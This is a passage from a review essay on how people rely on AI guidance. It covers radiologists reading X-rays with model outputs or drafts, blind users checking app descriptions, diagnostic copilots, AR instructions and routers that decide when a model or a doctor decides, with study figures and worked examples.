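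People with more knowledge of the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise gives no protection. But their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to radiologists.

### Judging before seeing the model's output

The other way to limit the model's influence is to ask for the person's view first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw an image classifier's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the output and could revise them.

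The classifier gave a confidence level for every finding and added a red triangle when confidence reached 60%. This makes it possible to see how much the triangle itself mattered:

| Classifier's confidence | Finding reported, output shown from the start | Finding reported, own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

Findings just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally likely to be real. Yet a triangle more than doubled the share that participants reported when they saw the output from the start. The increase was smaller for participants who had judged first. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Participants reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings when they saw the output first and 65% when they judged first. They may have examined urgent findings more carefully whether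 or not the classifier flagged them.

Those who judged first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, and only about 5% of those that differed from the classifier's. Bad advice doesn't seem to explain this, since the classifier got 94% of findings right, compared with 90% for this group and 91% for the group that saw its output from the start. People can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to, so judging first may stop them from anchoring on the model but lead them to anchor on their own first answer.

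Lower agreement is therefore not the same as better reliance. To see the difference, the researchers looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the answer key is most reliable:

| Accuracy of participants | Output shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 96% | 94% |
| Classifier wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first raised accuracy by four points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by two when the classifier was right. If a classifier is right 94% of the time, the loss is 0.94 × 2 = 1.88 points and the gain is 0.06 × 4 = 0.24 points, so overall accuracy falls by about 1.6 points. Judging first would raise overall accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than a third of the time. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but the calculation shows why a hospital can't choose the order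 by counting how often people disagree with the classifier.

Judging first still has value if the errors the model causes are worse than those it fails to prevent, or if the hospital wants a second opinion independent of the model. Contrary to expectations, judging first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But participants who judged first found the model's output less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

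### A simulation of who should follow

*When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) uses a computer simulation to study the question of order. Two agents, a simulated human and a simulated AI system, make a long series of small decisions, each of which can succeed or fail. An agent's next decision tends to succeed if the weighted average of its past successes is above a threshold, and to fail if it is below. The human gives more weight to recent decisions, while the AI system weights everything in its memory equally.

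In this example, a record has two failures followed by two successes, and the threshold for succeeding next is an invented 0.6. The AI system weights all four results equally, which gives an average of 0.5, so it fails next. The human's weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which give an average of 0.7, so the human succeeds. The human recovers faster from a bad start because recent results count more, but a couple of recent failures can also outweigh early successes.

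Because of this difference, order matters when one agent starts where the other stopped. The best results came when the AI system followed a human who was doing well, because the system preserved and extended the human's work. When the AI system went first, the human used only the latest part of its work. In some settings, the system generated more than 3.5 times as many intermediate solutions as the human used. When the AI system followed a human who was doing badly, it continued the failure, and an agent that ignored the past and decided at random did better.

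These results follow largely from the rules of the simulation, as the authors acknowledge. The simulated AI knows nothing the human doesn't, and it works by averaging past decisions, which real models don't do. The authors also compared ways of predicting how share prices respond to mergers. Starting from variables an expert would choose worked slightly better than letting a program search everything. But none of the methods beat predicting the past average, and the comparison tested choices of variables rather than people working with an AI system.

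The simulation is useful because it illustrates the risk of inherited mistakes. Experiments by Restrepo and colleagues showed that vision-language models can repeat mistakes from accompanying text. Judging first therefore gives the doctor an independent check only if the model doesn't see the doctor's judgement.

### When the model writes the draft

Hospitals that use models to draft reports have chosen the opposite order, in which the model writes first and the doctor edits and signs. Two small studies from the chip maker NVIDIA suggest that this saves time, which makes it attractive.

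In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two experienced radiologists each read ten chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they first dictated a report without help, then saw the image again with a list of the model's findings, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report they could copy and edit. For abnormal X-rays, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the draft. For normal ones, it hardly changed, because hospital software already supplies a standard normal report.

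The list of findings saved the radiologists almost no time because they still had to locate and describe each finding. AI help saved time mostly by sparing them the writing. This puts hospitals in a difficult position, since the form of help that leaves the description to the doctor also saves the least work.

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with CT scans, again with two radiologists and ten cases. Average reported time fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. The radiologists rated the statement "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions" at 4.95 out of 5.

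That rating is very weak evidence. A radiologist who notices that a draft is misleading them will correct it, so the bias that matters is the kind they don't notice. Testing for it would require giving radiologists drafts with known errors and counting how many of those errors reached the final report. The CT paper describes its results as preliminary impressions and calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

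A bigger problem is that the radiologists in both studies had already interpreted each case themselves before they saw the draft. The images were therefore familiar, which exaggerates the time saved, and the radiologists had their own opinion to compare with the model's, which should reduce anchoring. In the CT study, they strongly agreed in every rating that they would re-examine a scan if the model's reading differed from theirs. In ordinary use, a doctor who starts from a draft may not have an earlier opinion to compare it with.

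### Where readers look

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues tracked the eye movements of eight people as they reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays. Four were novices, including two medical students, and the other four were residents with more training. They typed free text in the first session, filled in an empty template in the second, and in the third received the template already filled in with an image classifier's answers. The classifier was not a vision-language model, but readers could accept or change its answers as they would a draft.

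| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Novices' agreement with experts | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Experienced readers' agreement with experts | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Time novices' gaze rested on the X-ray | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Time experienced readers' gaze rested on the X-ray | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

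The draft improved agreement in both groups and brought the novices level with the experienced readers, at 0.71 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The classifier's answers may therefore have mattered more to the final report than the reader's own skill. The classifier alone scored 0.81, so some of the readers' changes to its answers made the report worse. The researchers had described the classifier as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

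Khoobi and colleagues conclude that templates direct attention towards the image, and the share of looking time that novices spent on the X-ray did rise, from about 68% with free text to 74% with either template. But they looked at it for less than a third as many seconds with the filled-in template as with free text. This could mean that they searched more efficiently or less thoroughly. The study did not report how often readers caught the classifier's mistakes, so it is unclear which.

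The template affected readers' attention even when the classifier had filled in nothing. Readers concentrated on the areas it covered and tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and structures outside the lungs and heart. It had no field for a collapsed lung or a broken bone. A blank form with fixed questions can therefore steer a doctor much as a selective description does.

The sessions always came in the same order and used the same X-rays, at least two weeks apart, so practice could explain part of the gain in speed. The empty template also accounts for most of that gain, 51 of the 63 seconds. The differences in gaze between the empty and the filled-in template were not statistically significant, so the fall from 16.5 to 8.8 seconds could be due to chance.

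### What the law asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

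Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. It mentions systems that provide information as well as those that provide recommendations, so withholding the recommendation doesn't take a high-risk system outside the rule. This fits the house-price evidence, where information alone could mislead everybody.

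Medical imaging software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in such products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Neither date has arrived, so hospitals have not yet seen how regulators will judge whether oversight of an imaging model is effective.

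Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules like this wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required. He compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people often cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognise a wrong recommendation. The requirement can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person who was supposed to catch them.

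A doctor can know about automation bias and have full authority to reject a draft, yet still sign it with an error in place. In the trial that Sánchez describes, a course on AI did not fully protect physicians from altered suggestions.

Green's objection applies less fully to radiology than to the government offices he studied. A radiologist can read the X-ray without the model, whereas an official may have no independent way to check a risk score. Experienced doctors also resisted wrong advice in several experiments. But radiologists can oversee a model only if they read the images themselves, and a hospital that introduces drafts to halve reading times will probably expect them to spend less time doing so on each case.

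He proposes that institutions should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review that evidence. For draft reports, a hospital could put known errors into a sample of drafts, have its own radiologists edit them under normal time pressure, and count how many errors remain when they sign.

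## What if the person cannot check the image or must act at once?

A radiologist who doubts a model's description of an X-ray can look at the X-ray, but a blind person who asks a phone app for the dose on a medicine bottle can't look at the label, or tell from the answer whether the model read it or guessed. A cook wearing a headset can see the pan but can't easily check the model's guidance with busy hands and only a few seconds before the eggs set. Both the blind person and the cook may follow wrong guidance without being careless.

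People also differ in how well they can manage without a model. Radiologists can read X-rays unaided, but a blind person alone with a printed label may learn nothing from it and have to wait for a sighted helper. An app that is sometimes wrong can therefore be worth following on the colour of a shirt, but not on a dose of medicine.

### What blind people want from a guide

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, studied guidance for walking and finding objects. They collected 1,152 photos of streets and rooms. A language model wrote requests that a blind person might make in each place, such as help entering a named shop, and sighted people removed the implausible ones. Several vision-language models then answered the remaining requests.

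Eight people with blindness or low vision judged samples of the answers over two rounds. In the first, six participants rated how afraid an answer would make them, whether they could act on it, whether it said enough, how concise it was and how good it was overall. They wanted a brief overview, then details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings to watch out for cars less useful. The researchers turned this feedback into a template with a scene description, the main obstacles and numbered steps, and participants in the second round strongly preferred answers that followed it. They also preferred answers that a person had corrected, without being told which these were, but disagreed about how much detail to include. The study took place in interviews and online, so it measured participants' preferences and did not test whether the directions would get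 them to their destination.

To assess accuracy, 25 sighted people scored about 2,100 answers written to the template. They rated most of them entirely safe and actionable, but directions and distances were often wrong. Nearly 1,000 answers contained hallucinations, which the researchers defined to include repetition and steps in the wrong order. An answer with a wrong turn is unlikely to be entirely safe, but the safety scale mostly concerned the kind of action, and answers scored lower if they told a blind person to "watch" or "see" something.

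In one of the paper's examples of an improved answer, the user wants to enter the first building on the left, and the model writes, "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although 10 o'clock is to the left. It also places the building 15 to 20 metres away but gives only 8 to 10 steps to reach it. A blind reader could catch both contradictions from the text alone, but a consistent answer would not have shown whether the building was there.

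### An evaluator trained to predict the scores

Asking blind people to test every new model is impractical, so Kim and colleagues trained an evaluator, VL-GUIDE-S. It is a vision-language model with an extra layer that outputs a score instead of text. The first stage of training minimises

Σ (r − h)²,

where r is the evaluator's score for an image and a text, and h is the score that people gave. The second stage freezes the model and fits a simple linear layer that turns its internal representation into separate scores for direction, distance, safety and the other criteria. GPT-4o mini supplied the scores for this stage, on about 1,570 answers, and the researchers kept the human scores for testing.

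VL-GUIDE-S matched human scores better than an existing multi-criteria evaluator and was much faster. Blind participants' own preferences were harder to predict. The best of the smaller evaluators the researchers tried first had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with those preferences (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement), which was one reason they moved to a larger model.

The evaluator could train better guides, as SLOG's surrogate trained report generators. But the ratings here measure how good a text seemed, while SLOG's measured whether a decision was right. In the experiment on spotting AI-written posts, guidance that people preferred did little to improve their decisions. To test whether guidance helps here, researchers would count how many people reached the door.

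### Wrong answers in daily life

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. Participants photographed something with an app built on GPT-4o, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. About 92% of the first descriptions contained nothing invented. The answers to questions were much worse:

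| Response to an answerable question | Share of 549 questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 6.4% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% |
| No answer | 14.8% |

About 26% of the answers the app did give therefore contained something false. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of 446 ratings fell in the two lowest categories. Low ratings typically followed errors that participants had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. The app told one man that no blue mould was visible on his cheese, but a friend saw some. Another participant learned during boarding that the app had misread a seat number. Undiscovered errors cannot lower a trust rating, so the high ratings may partly reflect how hard the answers were to check.

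Reading text was the most common request, and the app gave false information in 34.6% of these cases. The errors included wrong cooking times and doses, such as 100 mg for 200 mg. *Say It My Way* (2026), another study of blind people using such systems, found that participants checked text less often than descriptions or locations. One participant trusted the text on packages because "the app would not invent information". The two studies had different participants, but together they suggest that blind users check text the least, even though errors in reading it are among the most common.

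The diary study does not show how often someone acted on a false answer. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and current models probably read labels better than GPT-4o did. Still, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of six participants' entries, reported that people trusted the app even for advice on medical doses.

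### Ways of checking without sight

Blind people can check an answer by touch or smell, take another photo, try a second app or, when the stakes are high, ask someone who can see. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) studied such strategies with 26 blind participants. In its diary study, a man setting up a printer rejected an app's claim that the printer had braille markings. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites earlier work in which exploring an image by touch made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. It also notes that heat maps are inaccessible to blind users.

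Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison between apps. Fifteen blind participants, some with light perception, had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. They worked from a single description, from a list of nine descriptions by three models, or from a merged version that set out where the nine agreed and disagreed:

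| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the merged version, participants flagged 104 claims as false or speculative, and 91 of those flags (88%) were correct, compared with 18 of 23 (78%) with one description. So they did not simply become suspicious of everything. But nine descriptions also contain more false claims to find than one, and the counts don't show how many errors participants missed.

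When people had a single description, they judged its reliability by its detail and tone. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no hesitant language, although it was among those with the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions, they based nearly every flag on an inconsistency among them. This can also mislead, as when a participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. It would be more dangerous if all the models misread the dose on a label in the same way, because the merged version would list the wrong dose under "agreements", the part that one participant said made her feel "pretty secure".

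### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Doctors in a consultation can check what a patient tells them, but they have to do it while keeping the conversation going. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a system that transcribes the conversation and shows possible diagnoses, brief reasons and further questions as text on a screen. The study involved no images, so it is evidence about real-time guidance, not about vision-language models.

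Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned each consultation to be held with or without the copilot. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses:

| | Without copilot | With copilot | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
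| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1) |

The second row is better evidence about the decision, because a doctor could score higher on the first measure by adding one of the copilot's suggestions without believing it. The doctors in the comparison group also had no reference works or internet searches, which they would have in practice. The company that makes the copilot is among the paper's listed author affiliations.

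To look for over-reliance, the researchers ran the copilot in the background even when doctors could not see it. This shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the system by themselves, which most of the experiments on wrong advice could not separate from its influence. The second row below assumes that the copilot's main suggestion was right in all consultations where the researchers did not class it as wrong:

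| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |
| Copilot right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |

Most of the 57% was error that doctors shared with the model, not over-reliance, but separating the two required the condition in which the suggestion was hidden. Seeing the suggestion appears to have moved doctors towards it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, and they gained overall because it was right more often than not. The evidence that wrong suggestions caused harm is weak, because the adjusted difference for them was 17.0 points with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which includes zero.

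The copilot helped mainly in the harder half of the cases, where doctors did 43.9 points better with it in the hardest quarter and 31.1 points better in the next. In the easiest quarter, they did 7.7 points worse with it. The researchers defined difficulty by how well doctors had done without the copilot, which exaggerates this pattern. Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the copilot.

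In a consultation, the copilot can also influence what evidence exists, because a patient's history depends on what the doctor asks, whereas an X-ray is taken before anyone reads it. If the copilot suggests questions about the wrong disease, the doctor may collect evidence that fits that disease and never ask the question that would have ruled it out. The study did not test whether this happened.

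### Instructions in the field of view

Augmented-reality headsets lay text or marks over what the wearer sees. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room for one object among 48 while the headset cued its location. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The most helpful cue was also the one people more often followed without looking carefully at the scene. The cues did not come from a vision-language model, but cues from one would pose the same difficulty, because people who rely on a mark instead of searching are less likely to notice when it is in the wrong place.

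*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did use a vision-language model. Twelve participants each made a scented candle and microwaved scrambled eggs while the model processed the view from the headset's camera and gave spoken and written guidance. They did one task with a basic version that worked from the written instructions and the other with RegulAR, which used the same model but also kept a map of the steps, their order and which ones were complete.

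The basic version often lost track. It kept telling one participant to add milk that was already in the eggs, and the mixture ended up over-diluted. The milk was probably hard to see once it was stirred in, so the participant could check the repeated instruction only from memory.

False alarms were the larger problem overall. The basic version detected about 12 of 18 skipped steps but also gave 45 false warnings, so roughly four in five of its skipped-step warnings were wrong. RegulAR detected about 16 of 21 and gave 5 false warnings. These figures don't show how often people obeyed the warnings. Six participants also said that some of RegulAR's help came too late. It examined the camera images every five seconds, and a warning about an ingredient helps little once the cook has added it.

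Participants felt more confident with RegulAR (5.33 out of 7, compared with 4.25), and some worried less about mistakes. That is reasonable if the system catches most errors, but it missed about a quarter of skipped steps, and a cook who relies on its warnings may stop checking for skipped steps.

Another approach is to help people understand the task well enough to question a step. *From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025) added short questions to headset instructions for making coffee and assembling circuits. The questions asked people to challenge an assumption or imagine a different situation. The 16 participants scored higher on a quiz about the task and sought more information when they had these questions. Someone who knows why a step matters is better able to notice a wrong one, but the quiz did not measure whether participants noticed wrong steps.

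### Speech, text and overlays

None of these studies gave people the same wrong guidance in different forms. What each form lets a person verify can still be compared:

| Form | What it makes easier to check | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The scene itself, because eyes and hands stay free | The words disappear, so comparing two statements takes memory |
| Text on a screen | The exact wording, and one statement against another | Reading takes attention from the patient or the task |
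| Overlay | Whether a mark is on the right object | The mark draws attention away from the rest of the scene |

Blind users usually hear text through a screen reader, so length matters a lot to them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 13 of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, and some could not keep track of the contradictions. Headings and a short list of disagreements let them return to the doubtful point.

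Sighted users can combine forms of guidance. One participant in the cooking study distrusted the basic version's voice and relied on the written instructions, which would not have been possible with speech alone. An overlay would not have prevented the mistake with the milk, because marking the carton would have identified the right object for the wrong action. With a visible list of completed steps, as in RegulAR, the cook can compare the instruction with what has already been done, provided that the model detected the milk being added.

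## When should the model guide, decide or stay silent?

Guidance does not help in every case. ConfGuide's arguments made simulated doctors worse at recognising edema, and the copilot in Madrid helped family doctors with hard cases but not with the easiest ones. A system could therefore choose, case by case, whether to answer, help the doctor or stay silent. This may raise accuracy, but the system would then partly determine who makes each decision.

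### A router with three choices

Sun and colleagues introduced learning to defer with guidance, in which the router can choose the model alone, an unaided doctor, or a doctor who decides with the model's help. The model stays fixed. The router learns from past cases that include the correct answer and the answers given by the model, by unaided doctors and by doctors with the model's help. In a simple version, it estimates how likely each option is to be right and picks the one with the highest estimate.

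Suppose the router has estimated the following error rates for three X-rays (all figures are invented):

| X-ray | Model alone | Unaided doctor | Doctor with help | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with clear lungs | 2% | 4% | 3% | Model alone |
| Man with the cough | 20% | 15% | 8% | Doctor with help |
| Rotated bedside image with a faint shadow | 35% | 12% | 18% | Unaided doctor |

With the best choice each time, the average error is (2 + 8 + 12) ÷ 3 = 7.3%, compared with 19.0% for the model alone, 10.3% for unaided doctors and 9.7% for doctors who always receive help. On the rotated image, the model often misreads the shadow and misleads some doctors, so doctors do better without its help.

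Doctors' time also costs something. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, include this by adding fees:

total cost = expected error + reader's fee + advice fee.

Suppose we add a penalty of 5 points to the expected error when a doctor reads the X-ray, and 2 more when the model advises the doctor. The total for the man's X-ray is then 20 if the model decides alone, 15 + 5 = 20 if a doctor decides unaided, and 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 if a doctor decides with advice. Advice is worth giving to a doctor only if it lowers that doctor's expected error by more than the penalty for advice. A doctor who is less accurate alone can therefore be the best choice if advice helps that doctor enough.

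Montreuil and colleagues also prove that an obvious way of training such a system can fail. It scores the choice of reader and the choice of advice separately and multiplies the two scores. Suppose reader A has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while reader B costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is A without advice. But one common version of the method ranks readers by

2 × √(cost without advice × cost with advice),

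which is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so it picks B. Advice that A would never receive counts against A. Scoring every combination of reader and advice as a separate option avoids this mistake.

### The test on 324 chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues tested their router on Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without a model's help. The help consisted of probabilities for 14 findings, not text. They repeated the test on two larger collections:

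| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Doctors alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Doctors with help | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Router without the option of help | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Router with the option of help | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the router with the option of help made about a third as many errors as doctors who always had help, and it sent only 38.2% of cases to a doctor.

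The Collab-CXR results in the table are based on pooled answers, not on the work of any single doctor. Up to ten radiologists had read each image, in varying combinations, so the researchers combined their answers into one imaginary reader. This gave the router enough data to learn from, but a hospital would send each case to one person, whose opinion is usually less accurate than a pooled one. Pooling also hides the differences between doctors that a router is supposed to use.

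The two larger collections contain real readings by unaided doctors but none by aided doctors. The researchers simulated the aided doctors and the model by randomly changing some of the correct answers, with a different error rate for each disease. The results show that a router can find such a pattern when researchers build it into the data, but they are not evidence about how doctors respond to help.

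Surprisingly, the router scored 97.5% when its only input was the name of the disease in question. This matched the best version with more information, and adding image features lowered the score to 94.4%. A router that uses only the disease name is a fixed list with 14 entries, so every question about an enlarged heart goes to the same kind of reader, whether the X-ray is easy or hard.

It is also unclear why the option of help produced such a large gain, 5.5 points. Without it, the router scored exactly what the model scored alone, as if it had left every case to the model. Sun and colleagues suspect that this router overfitted the small dataset. If so, part of the gain comes from comparing a router that learned its task with one that didn't. They simulated helped doctors to resemble the real ones, setting the simulated doctors' accuracy between the model's and unaided doctors' in all but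 7% to 14% of cases. Helped doctors would therefore rarely be the best choice, so adding them as an option should not change much.

### When help adds little

A larger experiment supports this doubt. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an image classifier's predictions. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the classifier was very confident but made performance worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve the radiologists' performance, so they had useful information that the classifier lacked.

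The researchers explain this with a model of how radiologists revise their opinions. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The estimates imply roughly

log-odds with help = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the classifier,

where the evidence is the log-odds of the classifier's prediction minus the log-odds of the disease's usual frequency. The small weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the classifier too little credit. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image.

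Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a doctor and the classifier each estimate a 30% probability that a patient has it, based on the same faint shadow. The classifier's estimate adds no new information, so the doctor should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the estimate gets an evidence value of 1.35. The shadow is then counted twice, which moves the doctor's log-odds from −0.85 to about −0.40, or a probability of 40%.

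Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, based on the classifier's prediction. Most cases went either to the classifier alone or to a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist with help. This conflicts with the findings of Sun and colleagues, who found a large benefit from including help as an option. Agarwal and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it rests on how individual radiologists behaved, not on a pooled reader. However, the radiologists saw probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to generative AI, which would include text from a vision-language model.

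The same pattern appeared when researchers tried out whole arrangements on people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's estimate as the help. "Confident" in the table means that the estimate was far enough from 50% for the model to do better than a person:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
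|---|---|
| People decide everything without help | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with help | 72.3% |
| Model decides the confident cases, people the rest without help | 74.7% |
| Model decides the confident cases, people the rest with help | 74.9% |

If the model had decided every case, it would have scored about 73.3%, so people contributed something. But once the model had taken the confident cases, helping people with the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Help was most informative on the confident cases, which people no longer saw. When people did see those cases, they used the help poorly. They trusted their own judgement too much, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when its confidence was 50%.

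Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The reason to keep people involved in a task like this would then have to be something other than accuracy.

### Advice only when it is worth the interruption

A system that leaves every decision to the doctor can still choose when to give advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose a rule for this. The doctor decides first. If the system disagrees, it compares the expected loss with and without its advice. With advice, the loss is

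p × (loss if the doctor adopts the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss if the doctor keeps the first decision) + α,

where p is the chance that this doctor will accept the advice, and α is the cost of the time and effort the doctor spends on the disagreement. Without advice, it is simply the loss from the doctor's first decision. The system gives the advice only if that lowers the loss.

Suppose a doctor has judged the coughing man's heart normal, and the system puts the chance that it is enlarged at 80%. A wrong decision costs 1, and α is 0.1, so ten disagreements cost as much as one wrong decision. Without advice, the expected loss is 0.80. For two different doctors, the loss with advice is:

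| Chance that the doctor accepts | Expected loss with advice | System's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.60 | Advise |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.84 | Withhold |

Both doctors are equally likely to be wrong, but the system stops advising the one who rarely takes advice. This is efficient when advice would only waste time, but a patient's diagnosis may then depend on how stubborn the doctor is, which is uncomfortable.

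The method partly addresses this problem because it also trains the system to find advice that a particular person is likely to accept. In one test, a simulated heart doctor was right for 90% of men and 60% of women but 97.5% confident about everyone. The system learned to contradict this doctor less often than a conventional adviser would, but it corrected more mistakes because its advice was more accurate and more confident.

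In tests on heart disease, loan applications and staff departures, the selective system improved on the simulated expert's decisions or at least did no harm, after accounting for the burden of disagreements. A conventional adviser, trained only to be accurate, often made results worse, sometimes even when it was more accurate than the expert. But Wolczynski and colleagues simulated all the experts and their responses to advice, and used tabular data rather than images. To use the method, a hospital would need records of each doctor's initial decisions, confidence and reactions to earlier advice.

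The formula also assumes that withholding advice leaves the doctor's decision unchanged. That holds for a single case, since the doctor has already decided. But over time, doctors may learn to treat silence as agreement, as mammogram readers probably did in the experiment on missed cancers. A doctor who expects the system to object to serious mistakes might be less careful with the first decision.

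### What deferral does to the people who receive the cases

Routing rules usually assume that a doctor's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the doctor sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first examined which cases routers send to people, using a chest X-ray dataset in which 3.2% of the training images showed pneumothorax. Three routing methods, each set to send 10% of all cases to people, sent between 38% and 48% of the X-rays with pneumothorax.

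A router is partly meant to do this, because a model that has seen few examples of a disease should get help with it. If pneumothorax was as rare in the test images as in training, it would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the doctor's cases, more than usual but still a minority. The imbalance was greater when the researchers removed most examples of one class from the training data. About 90% of the galaxy pictures that two of the methods then sent to people belonged to that class.

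To see how such a set affects people, the researchers had 226 online participants label 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The share of smooth galaxies was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the participant. The researchers didn't tell participants this share or whether their answers were right.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
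| 50% | 72% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 65% |

Participants did worst on whichever kind they saw most. Research on visual search would predict the opposite, since airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues compare the participants to a student who has answered "B" six times in a row and changes the next answer because another B seems unlikely. In the unbalanced sets, participants who switched after a long run of identical answers were more often wrong. That analysis was exploratory, but the main effect was clear.

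Radiologists are used to long runs of normal X-rays, so they might not react this way. They could also have the opposite problem and miss the rare disease. In either case, a router trained on doctors' accuracy with an ordinary mix of patients would be using outdated figures once it changed that mix. The galaxy experiment gives some support to Nash and colleagues' concern about radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays, although it did not test people on X-rays. Pesenti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, telling people that their cases are not a typical sample and building routers that predict how the mix will affect them.

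### A model that assigns the moves

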